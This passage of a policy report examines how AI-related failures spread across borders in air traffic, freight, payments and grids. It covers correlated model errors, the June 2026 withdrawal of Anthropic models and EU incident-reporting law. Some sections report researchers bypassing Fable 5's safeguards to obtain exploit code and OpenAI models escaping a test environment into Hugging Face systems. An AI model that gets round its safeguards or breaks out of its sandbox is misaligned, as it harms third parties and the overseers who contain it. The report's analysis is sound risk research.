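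The disruption reached travellers abroad because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. CTV News' *U.S. FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that cancelled thousands of flights* (2026) reported cancellations and suspensions around the world. A smaller failure can also affect flights in another country. When the control centre in Minneapolis paused traffic in August 2026, the pause delayed or diverted flights from Halifax, Ottawa, Montreal and Toronto, according to Aero Corner's *An FAA Equipment Outage and Northeast Storms Grounded Over 1,000 US Flights*.

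Funk (2026), in *Flights halted at airports across US due to air traffic control*, noted that the FAA had grounded all flights only once before since the attacks of September 2001. That was in January 2023, when contractors accidentally deleted files while synchronising a database of safety notices with its backup. The link between a system and its backup was also part of the problem in Britain.

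### Eurocontrol's shared picture

European air traffic has an advantage over banking and cloud services because its national authorities share an operations centre. Eurocontrol's centre distributes flight plans for the participating countries, so it knows which flights each country expects. It uses these plans and position reports from national systems to estimate how many aircraft will enter each block of airspace in the coming hours. If a country has to reduce traffic, its staff agree a limit with Eurocontrol, which gives the affected flights new departure times.

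On 28 August, NERL first formally contacted Eurocontrol at 10:43, and Eurocontrol published restrictions at 10:45 that took effect at 11:00. In the PayPal case, BaFin and the CSSF each had half of the evidence and no shared control room. During Microsoft's outage, only Microsoft could see the whole failure, and most authorities had to wait for it to publish an account. Eurocontrol, which is neither the company at fault nor a national supervisor, can help limit the damage while a failure is still going on.

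Eurocontrol's view has limits. NERL made that first call more than two hours after its system failed, so the notice came late, and some small airports and airlines first heard about the problem from the media. Eurocontrol also sees traffic but not the programs that national services run. It had added Deauville to the plan by following its normal procedure, and it had no reason to know that NERL's software would confuse Deauville with a lake in North Dakota. The departure limits also do not cover flights from distant airports or aircraft already in the air.

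Central coordination also creates a shared weak point. In April 2018, a mistake during software testing deleted flight plans from Eurocontrol's live system. Airlines had to refile many of them, and Eurocontrol warned that up to half of the roughly 29,500 flights that day could be delayed. National services kept controlling aircraft under a contingency plan with reduced capacity. Banks or cloud companies could coordinate through a shared centre in the same way, but they would need a similar fallback.

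### AI in freight and traffic flow

Most of the AI in transport predicts or recommends, and people or other programs act on the result. The main documented uses differ in how far a person stands between the model and the next country:

| Field | Example | What happens to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Customs paperwork | The delivery company UPS told investors in October 2025 that it was processing about 90% of its cross-border shipments without manual work, up from 21% in 2024 | It goes to customs as a declaration |
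| Customs inspection | US border officers use a model that looks for suspicious patterns in vehicles' crossing history | Officers decide whether to search |
| Ports | PortXchange, which grew out of the port of Rotterdam, combines shipping data with AI forecasts of port calls | Ship operators and terminals plan around them |
| Flight routing | Alaska Airlines has used Flyways, which suggests routes around weather and congestion, since 2021 | A dispatcher accepts or rejects each route |
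| Air traffic flow | Eurocontrol's control centre in Maastricht uses machine learning to predict the routes that aircraft will fly | Staff use the predictions to plan workloads |

AI that gives instructions to aircraft is still at the research stage. NATS, NERL's parent company, has worked with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter since 2021 on Project Bluebird, which trains AI agents to control traffic in a digital copy of UK airspace.

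UPS's automated customs declarations deserve the closest attention because each one becomes an official record in another country. The company had good reason to automate, since American tariff changes in 2025 ended the exemption for low-value parcels and greatly increased the number that needed full customs processing. But a system that misread a product description could file the same mistake for every similar parcel before a customs officer questioned the first one.

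### How a wrong number becomes the next country's data

Suppose a model predicts that a container ship will reach Rotterdam at 06:00, with a typical error of five hours either way. The port's message to a German rail company has one field for the arrival time, so the company receives "06:00" and no warning about the error. It books a train, and a warehouse in Switzerland schedules its staff around that train. If the ship arrives at 18:00, both firms have acted on an estimate without knowing how uncertain it was. Checking with each other would not have helped, because both times came from the same forecast.

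Risk scores cross borders in a similar way. Under the EU's advance cargo system, which was extended to road and rail in 2025, carriers send data about goods before the goods arrive. The country where the goods first enter the EU leads the risk analysis and shares the data and results with other countries on the route. If a trained model in that first country gives a dangerous consignment a low score, customs officers further along the route will see that another country's system has already assessed it. With thousands of other consignments waiting, they will probably inspect something else. They may not know that a model produced the score.

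A score that is too high is easier to notice but can cause trouble sooner. In a hypothetical customs service that handles a million parcels a day, a model flags 0.5%, or 5,000, and staff can inspect 6,000. If an update raises the share to 2%, the model flags 20,000 and the backlog grows by 14,000 a day. Customs can also tell an air carrier not to load a consignment, so a mistaken score in Europe could leave a parcel on the ground in Asia. Staff at that airport would see the instruction, but their country's authorities would have no right to examine the model.

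No documented freight disruption seems to have spread across borders in this way because of an AI error. The UK failure shows that even correct data can cause disruption if the receiving program cannot handle it. Route-planning tools could make such failures more likely because they try combinations that a human dispatcher would not, and each accepted route goes to several countries' computers as an ordinary flight plan.

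It would help if the messages included the likely error of each arrival forecast, and the model and version that produced each risk score. If a supplier admitted a fault, a country could then use the model and version to find every affected consignment. Receiving systems could also reject impossible values, such as a ship arriving before it had left its last port.

Corrections also matter, because other countries may act on an error before anyone finds it. Correction already works for flight plans, where an amended plan replaces the earlier one in each country's system. The manufacturer of NERL's software gave this as a reason not to discard a faulty plan, since a later amendment might refer to a plan the system had never stored. A freight system that set bad records aside would have to keep them and attach any correction that arrived before staff had looked at the original.

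## One AI model used in many countries: shared errors and the withdrawal of June 2026

A customs service that relies on another country's risk score also takes on any errors in that score. Two customs services that exchange no data can still make the same mistake on the same day if they use the same AI model. Both would also lose the model at the same time if the supplier's servers failed, or if the supplier's government ordered it to cut off foreign customers, as the United States did in June 2026.

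Large language models make such common-mode failures more likely. These AI systems learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, answer questions and carry out tasks, so a few companies sell the same general-purpose models to banks, grid operators and freight firms. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical study, shows that if all the AI agents in a group run on one model, the group's average loss in the worst cases cannot fall below a certain floor, however many agents it contains. Mixing models from different suppliers reduces this risk only if those models make different mistakes.

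### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random picking would have produced a match a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

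Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An operator that buys the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore get less independence than it hoped.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate CVs for job openings. They then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with only 0.3% (0.75 to the twentieth power) if the firms had chosen applicants at random. This comparison overstates the models' effect, though, because 20 good recruiters would also turn down many of the same people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any measure of excessive agreement depends on how researchers define independence and which models and questions they include. A hard question with one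 tempting wrong answer can lead unrelated models to make the same mistake.

For an operator, how often models fail together matters more than why. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 suppliers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, based on how strongly the errors of each pair of models were related, predicted that all of them would fail only 2.3%.

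Pairwise figures can mislead in this way because they don't determine how often all the models in a group fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. If A fails questions 1 and 2, B fails 1 and 3, and C fails 1 and 4, then each pair shares exactly one failure, and all three models fail question 1. If C fails 2 and 3 instead, each pair still shares exactly one failure, but all three models never fail the same question.

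With only 17 problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also reflect a wrong answer key or faulty marking, since Chen had already replaced one automatic marker that scored wordy models incorrectly. The rate also depends on the test format. On graduate-level science questions, the models failed together 12.7% of the time when they had to write out their answers, well above the multiple-choice rate. With many models and four options, at least one model usually picks the right letter by luck.

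A second model can also check the first one's work. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 freely downloadable models from five families on true and false claims, and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false one. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

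share both accept = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, r averaged 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those values to a hypothetical first model that accepts 20% of false claims.

| Second model | Its own error rate | r | False claims that both accept |
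|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

The measured gain from mixing model families was similarly small. Pairs from the same family together accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for mixed pairs. Under another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse, accepting 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. An operator choosing a checker should probably give accuracy priority over using a different supplier.

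Control room operators rarely know the right answer at the time, so they can't count a model's errors. Gorbett and colleagues propose asking each model a question and its opposite. If a model answers yes when asked whether line A carries more power than line B, and also when asked whether it carries less, at least one answer is wrong, and operators can tell this without knowing the true flows. The check doesn't catch a model that consistently reverses the two lines.

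### From test questions to control rooms and fraud desks

The percentages from these tests do not apply to most AI in infrastructure. Demand-forecasting models and fraud classifiers are usually trained on an operator's own records, so two of them may have much less in common than two language models trained on the same websites. The findings apply more directly to AI assistants that summarise alarms or suggest repairs, because those generally run on language models.

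Fraud desks may do worse than the exam-question averages suggest, because fraudsters search for a model's weak spots and will try a trick that beat one bank's filter on the next bank. Banks could measure their exposure by running the same set of past frauds through all their filters and counting the cases that every filter misses. Grid operators could do something similar with demand forecasts, which they can check against actual demand the next day. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) studies shared AI errors using Metaculus, a public forecasting site, because its forecasts can also be checked against outcomes.

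The experiment closest to a real infrastructure task is a freight simulation in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). In it, 50 shippers chose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. Each shipper was an AI agent running on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. On the first day, up to 76% of the shippers using OpenAI's model asked for the same haulier, and Anthropic's and Google's models also chose it more often than any other. In the main test market, this haulier combined a low price with high reliability, so the choice was sensible for each shipper and became a problem only because the haulier could not carry everyone's goods.

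Splitting the shippers among the three suppliers had no clearly detectable effect. Showing each haulier's remaining capacity cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains. A simple scoring formula with no AI also concentrated demand strongly, so a common rule can cause the same crowding as a common model.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of a kind, such as hiring or lending, and concludes that the practice is less harmful than critics suppose. That may well be right for loans, where a mistake about one applicant does not usually make a mistake about another more harmful. In infrastructure, errors made at the same time can make each other worse. As in the earlier example of a shared forecast, countries that all misjudge demand on the same evening compete for the same reserves.

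### Does AI amplify failures or dampen them?

*SoK* (2026), by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviews 226 sources on advanced AI and the security of critical infrastructure. It describes several ways AI could amplify a failure. Automated decisions can spread a disturbance faster than people can respond, and one compromised model can affect every operator that uses it. AI systems that protect neighbouring equipment can also react to each other's corrections and make a disturbance grow.

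AI could limit the effects of failures by sorting alarms, investigating odd readings and summarising an incident for staff who have just arrived. Thapa and colleagues count these as benefits but note that operators need tools that raise few false alarms and explain their results clearly, as well as a person to confirm those results. Attackers can use AI without meeting these conditions.

Only 23 of the 226 sources dealt with failures passing between systems, compared with 157 on new means of attack and defence, and the reviewers call the evidence on such failures sparse. The review also covered accidents only if they were relevant to security, such as a loss of control or a poor response to an incident, whereas the Iberian blackout and the cloud outages were ordinary accidents. Several of the mechanisms it describes are plausible but have not yet appeared in a documented cross-border failure.

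The freight simulation found both amplification and dampening. On the first day, the agents amplified demand for one haulier. Its price then rose, and some agents moved to cheaper newcomers. Prices and capacity limits caused the dampening, and the models only responded to them. A similar comparison for electricity would replay the same disturbance on a simulated grid run by human operators, fixed rules and AI in turn. The French grid operator RTE's competitions for learning agents come fairly close, but they do not test what happens when several countries rely on the same agent.

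Until someone runs such tests, it makes sense to limit the damage an AI system can do. Thapa and colleagues recommend narrow permissions, isolation from other systems, a quick way to undo changes and human approval for risky steps. They would also judge a monitoring tool by how long unsafe behaviour lasts before it is contained. Detecting a fault in one second is of little use if the control room then needs 40 minutes to find out who may switch the system off.

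### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme, could use it.

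Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's models run on servers that customers reach over the internet, and the company could not reliably check their nationality as they connected. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, as explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

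| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 21:21 UTC | The order arrives, and Anthropic withdraws both models within hours |
| 26 June | The US government allows a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The dates after the order come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that other public models could find them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a legal analysis on the website Lawfare, reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as making a cyber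 weapon operable.

Rozenshtein thinks the Commerce Department most likely used a letter that imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export control law to remote access. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government did not publish the order, so the public knows its terms mainly from Anthropic.

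### Who lost access

The order took effect immediately, with no notice to customers. It reached Anthropic when it was late Friday evening in Europe and early Saturday morning in Japan. Anthropic may have had some warning, because Sacks said the administration had first asked the company to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company had refused.

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that Project Glasswing included 200 firms and that some domestic partners kept access to an earlier version of Mythos.

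There seems to be no documented case of a power, telecoms, payment or transport service outside the United States that failed or ran worse because of the order. The nearest report is *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access*, a post on the blog of the software company SoftwareSeni, which reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access 11 days after receiving it. If so, ENISA's access began around 1 June, more than a week before Mythos 5 came out, so it must have had either the earlier version or a promise of the new one. Anthropic's two statements do not mention ENISA, and the blog is weak evidence on its own.

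British banks had no access to Mythos before the withdrawal. At the end of May they were still waiting for it because of political and licensing delays, according to ThreatCluster's *UK Banks Denied Access to Mythos AI Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an automated news summary. OpenAI had meanwhile offered nine of them its own cybersecurity model.

The lack of recorded harm is only mildly reassuring. The models had been on sale for three days, so few operators would have rebuilt a critical process around them, and customers could return to the model they had used the week before. An order against a model that thousands of firms had relied on for a year would be a much harder test. Some harm would also be difficult to see, such as a security hole that a utility's staff would have found with Mythos 5 but missed without it.

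Organisations that operated and defended critical infrastructure in the United States were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, on 26 June, according to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors. On 30 June Anthropic was still discussing access for other partners, including international ones, with the government. In an update the next day, Anthropic announced that both models were back but did not list who could use Mythos 5.

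When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. A foreign engineer who had tested Fable 5 on control software in early June could therefore have got answers from Opus 4.8 in July, although Anthropic notifies users when this happens.

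### A safety measure with effects abroad

A government that restricts a model for safety reasons weighs the danger to its own country and may give less weight to disruption elsewhere, much as the German banks did when they refused PayPal's debits. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the order might lead other countries to conclude they should not build their future on American AI. In *Anthropic access cut by Washington*, the European newsletter TechLetters called the order a ready-made warning for Europe and the rest of the world.

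Other countries may also benefit from such an order. If a model helped criminals break into power companies, a grid operator in Spain would be safer without it on the market, even if its own staff lost a useful tool. So the case for the June order depends heavily on whether the danger was real. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit, and that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, withdrawing two American models achieved little. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

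Foreign operators and authorities could plan for such orders more easily if they knew the rules. The US government reportedly settled a framework for advanced models in early August but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. Anthropic was not the only company affected, since the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

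### Keeping a substitute ready

The usual advice that an operator should never depend on one model is good, but no substitute works equally well against every kind of failure.

| Substitute | The main model makes a mistake | Its supplier has an outage | Washington cuts off foreign users |
|---|---|---|---|
| An older model from the same supplier | Probably repeats many of the mistakes | Probably fails too | Works if the order covers only newer models, as in June |
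| Another American company's model | Catches some mistakes | Works | Fails if the order covers it too |
| A downloadable model on the operator's own computers | Catches some mistakes | Works | Keeps working |
| Fixed rules or staff | Make different mistakes | Work, at lower capacity | Work, at lower capacity |

Downloadable models offer the best protection against a legal order, because developers lose control of a model once they publish the numbers that make it up (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The operator then has to supply the computers, updates and security itself. Staff can take over from a model only where the volume of work is small, as the British air traffic failure showed.

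Replacing the model is easy in a chatbot but harder in a payment filter. A bank tests one model to choose the score at which it blocks a payment, and a score of 0.9 from another model may mean something different. The bank would need to run the substitute alongside the main model on some of its real payments to have a tested threshold ready when it switched.

Some operators don't know which model they depend on. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it and a regulated firm uses the result. Suppliers may keep what they know about risks confidential, and some risks appear only when their products interact. A utility that buys a maintenance tool may not learn that the tool runs on a restricted model until it stops working.

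Substitutes can also run short if everyone needs them at once. Suppose three suppliers handle 40%, 30% and 30% of the world's AI requests, and the largest goes offline. If its requests divide evenly between the other two, each has to handle 50% instead of 30%, or two-thirds more. Grid operators plan for such losses with the N-1 rule. An AI customer could arrange something similar by paying its second supplier to reserve capacity, much as grid operators pay for reserves they rarely use.

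The next order might cut off only foreign users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways of checking users' nationality. With such checks, Anthropic could have kept its American customers online in June and cut off only the rest. That would have spared many people, but it would also have given Washington less reason to end the restriction quickly, because American businesses would have kept their access.

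## Existing arrangements for reporting and sharing information

When an AI model fails in several countries at once, each operator that uses it reports to an authority in its own country, if it has to report at all. In the EU, the main reporting duties come from three laws. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, covers essential services such as energy, transport and telecoms. DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, covers banks and other financial firms. Article 73 of the AI Act places a separate reporting duty on the company that supplies the AI system.

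| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | The operator of the service | An incident that severely disrupts the service, costs the operator heavily or considerably harms others, or could do so | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notification in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| DORA | The financial firm | A "major" incident, judged by numerical thresholds | 4 hours after the firm classifies it as major and at most 24 after noticing it, second report 72 hours later, final report within another month |
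| AI Act, Article 73 | The supplier of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |

### One fraud filter in three countries

Suppose a Danish company runs a fraud-screening model on its own servers. A large Spanish bank, a small Polish bank and a Greek mobile operator send the model their customers' payments and refuse those it scores as suspicious. At 06:00 on a Tuesday the company installs a retrained version that mistakes many ordinary payments for fraud. The Spanish bank starts refusing 12% of its card payments and the Polish bank 4%, and many Greek customers can't top up their prepaid phones.

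| Hours after the update | What happens | Which authority learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All three operators notice the refusals and check their own systems | None |
| 3 to 5 | The operators phone the supplier one after another, and the supplier realises that three countries have the same problem | None |
| 6 | The Spanish bank classifies the incident as major | None |
| 7 | The supplier restores the old version and payments recover | None |
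| 10 | The Spanish bank's first notification is due | The Bank of Spain, which passes it to European authorities |
| 26 | The Greek operator's early warning is due, if it considers the incident significant | Greece's cybersecurity authority |
| 74 | The Greek operator's fuller notification is due | Greece's cybersecurity authority |
| 82 | The Spanish bank's second report is due | The Bank of Spain |
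| About a month later | Both operators send final reports on the cause | Each operator's own authority |

No authority has to be told about a fault until three hours after it ends. That is acceptable if the reports are meant for learning, but they would come too late to help anyone stop the failure.

The Polish bank doesn't have to report the incident. Under DORA, an incident at a critical service normally counts as major only if it crosses at least two of six thresholds. Microsoft's guidance page for its financial customers lists the criteria, which include the number of clients, the duration, the geographical spread and the economic impact. One threshold is 10% of payments or clients, or 100,000 clients. Press coverage or repeated complaints meet another. The Spanish bank crosses both, but the Polish bank, at 4%, has only the complaints. Poland's financial supervisor therefore gets no report,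 even though customers' cards fail in Kraków just as they do in Seville.

The Polish bank would probably cross a second threshold if it knew about the effects in Spain, because the rule on geographical spread covers supplier faults that affect financial firms in other countries. But the rule applies only as far as the bank has that information. The supplier has it, and DORA doesn't oblige the supplier to pass it on to its other customers.

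DORA does provide a way to detect this. Once the Bank of Spain has passed on the report, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank must assess whether it matters to supervisors in other countries and warn those it concerns. Financial firms must also keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, so the authorities could look up the Danish company and find the Polish bank. The register covers only financial firms, though, so the authorities could not use it to find the Greek mobile operator, and few other sectors have anything similar.

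Under NIS2, the Greek operator's early warning must indicate whether the incident may affect other countries. If so, the Greek authority must inform those countries and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The operator knows that its supplier is Danish but probably not who the supplier's other customers are, so Greece might warn Denmark but no other country.

Danish authorities could most easily inspect the supplier, but they may be the last to hear about the problem. If the supplier is large enough, NIS2 probably treats it as a cloud service, with reporting thresholds much like those for content delivery networks. Those thresholds mostly concern services that are slow or unavailable, and this service answered every request promptly. Another threshold covers damage to the integrity of customers' data, but it is unclear whether a wrong fraud score counts as damaged data.

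If the new version instead let fraud through, as PayPal's broken filter did, the error would take even longer to surface, and the banks might notice it only when customers complained weeks later. The reporting deadlines start when a firm becomes aware of an incident, so a bank that is slow to notice a failure can still report it on time.

The final reports should explain the cause, but both operators would have to rely on the supplier's account. If the model is a large language model, asking it why it refused a payment may not help because, as Reed and colleagues point out, it will produce a plausible explanation that need not be true. Both final reports could blame "a supplier's software error", and the authorities might never realise that they describe the same event.

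### How warnings travel between EU countries

Every EU country has at least one computer security incident response team, which receives reports and helps the organisations affected. These teams exchange technical details through a network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage cyber crises in each government. It assesses how serious a crisis is and prepares decisions for ministers. ENISA provides the secretariat for both networks, but it can't give orders to companies or governments.

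EU-CyCLONe deals with large-scale incidents, meaning those that exceed one country's ability to respond or significantly affect at least two. The Danish filter affects three countries, but a morning of refused payments would probably not count as a significant effect. The response teams might exchange a message about it if one of them thought to ask.

Financial authorities have a separate arrangement for cyber incidents that could spread through the financial system. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to that system as a whole, recommended it in 2021. In July 2024 the three European financial supervisory authorities announced that they would set it up as the EU systemic cyber incident coordination framework (EU-SCICF). It is meant to help supervisors, central banks and cybersecurity bodies communicate quickly during an incident and hold exercises beforehand. It doesn't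 replace the DORA reports, and a fault that ended after seven hours would probably not activate it.

NIS2 and DORA both cover accidents as well as attacks, but the networks grew out of cybersecurity, so their staff tend to look for an attacker. An analyst who finds that a retrained model caused the refusals has ruled out an attack and may reasonably close the file. The energy sector has the same emphasis. The European Commission's *network code on sector-specific rules for cybersecurity aspects of cross-border electricity flows* (2024) requires an EU-wide risk assessment, which considers the possible consequences of cyber-attacks, according to the *Supporting document risk assessment methodology*. The assessment would probably miss a forecast that is wrong in five countries on the same evening without any tampering.

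Eurocontrol provides a live picture of air traffic, and expert panels examine grid incidents afterwards. But a supervisor of banks or telecoms companies who suspects a shared fault has to phone other supervisors.

### Article 73 and the two-day limit

Fraud detection is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk list, so Article 73 would not apply to the Danish filter. It would probably not apply either if the company sold electricity demand forecasts to grid companies in the same three countries.

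The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk systems in 2026. According to the summary in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, demand forecasting used to optimise a grid is not high-risk if other systems handle safety, but a tool that looks for anomalies in grid data to monitor load or stability is. A system that adjusts traffic lights is also high-risk, while one that only gives traffic managers insights is not. The distinction depends on whether a system directly protects people or equipment. That is understandable in a product-safety law, but a forecasting system that isn't a safety device can still leave a grid short of reserves if its forecast is wrong.

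To be high-risk, an infrastructure system must also be used by an operator designated as a critical entity under another EU directive. Operators don't have to tell their suppliers about the designation, and may instead write high-risk requirements into their purchasing documents. The Danish company could therefore sell the same anomaly detector to three grid companies without knowing which sale had made it the supplier of a high-risk system.

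Suppose the anomaly detector is high-risk in all three countries and it fails, leading to blackouts. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) and the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, the report would travel as follows:

1. Each grid company informs the supplier and its national authority, within 24 hours of identifying the incident.
2. The supplier reports to the authority of every country where the incident occurred, at most two days after becoming aware of it. The first report may be incomplete.
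3. Each authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

The Commission would receive notifications from all three countries, while neither NIS2 nor DORA guarantees that any single body would. But the draft guidance covers what the Commission should then do only in a one-line placeholder that mentions an alert system.

The supplier must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The draft lists software updates and changed log files among the relevant alterations, so the rule also affects repairs. A sensible supplier would save a copy of the faulty model and its logs, send a short notice and restore the old version within an hour, but some might wait for legal advice while the failure continued.

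The two-day reporting limit covers very little, partly because it applies only to disruption that is both serious and irreversible. The European Commission's examples include a substation that would take years to replace and financial records that nobody can reconstruct. The Iberian blackout of 2025 would probably not have qualified even if an AI system had caused it, because power returned within 16 hours and the grid didn't need rebuilding. If the supplier can't yet tell whether the damage is permanent, the Commission's draft guidance still expects an initial report, so authorities would hear about some recoverable disruptions too.

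The second condition concerns duplicate reports. Article 73 requires suppliers of listed high-risk systems to report only violations of fundamental rights if they already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. The draft guidance applies this limit to the whole of the energy, water, road traffic and digital infrastructure sectors, because NIS2 and a related directive on critical entities cover them. One of its examples of a violation that must still be reported is an AI system that cuts off poorer districts first when electricity is short. If the same system cut off a whole region by mistake, the supplier would not have to report it under the AI Act.

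This reading is doubtful. The exemption in Article 73 is for suppliers that are themselves subject to equivalent duties, and a small software company may have none, even if its customers do. Elsewhere in the same draft, an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 should count as a serious incident under the AI Act. A supplier could not know whether the two-day limit applies to it until the Commission resolved this.

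### When the duty starts

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the digital omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

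Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the omnibus did not postpone. The *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a legal briefing, notes that the remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the reporting duty for listed uses. The later date is the more practical reading, since until then no supplier can be certain that it has a high-risk system to report on.

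Many systems will stay outside the rules even after December 2027. A system already on the market by then falls under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though suppliers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A model that a grid company installed in 2026 and retrains every night on new data may never count as significantly redesigned.

The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing the guidance. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its page *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the omnibus had taken effect.

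### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission has published a reporting template and said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines, including two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

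Companies and officials have already used this channel. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own models when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and the AI Office presented a review of recent incidents and other developments to an advisory forum.

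Reporting by developers depends on their knowing about a failure, which is a weakness for infrastructure. Reed and colleagues describe developers who understand their models' limitations but not how customers will use them, and users who know how they will use the models but not the limitations. If a Greek grid company buys a maintenance tool from a firm that built it on an American model, and the tool fails, the grid company will complain to that firm, and the American developer may never hear about it.

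When a developer sells a finished system built on its own model, the omnibus usually makes the AI Office the system's only supervisor, but national authorities still supervise critical infrastructure systems. The AI Office receives serious incident reports about the systems it supervises and passes the information to the country where the supplier or its legal representative is based. If an error in a credit-scoring tool from a supplier based in Ireland harmed people in Portugal, for example, the AI Office might receive the report and pass the information to Ireland. The amendment doesn't expressly require the AI Office to tell Portugal, although officials could still do so.

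### Joint oversight of critical suppliers

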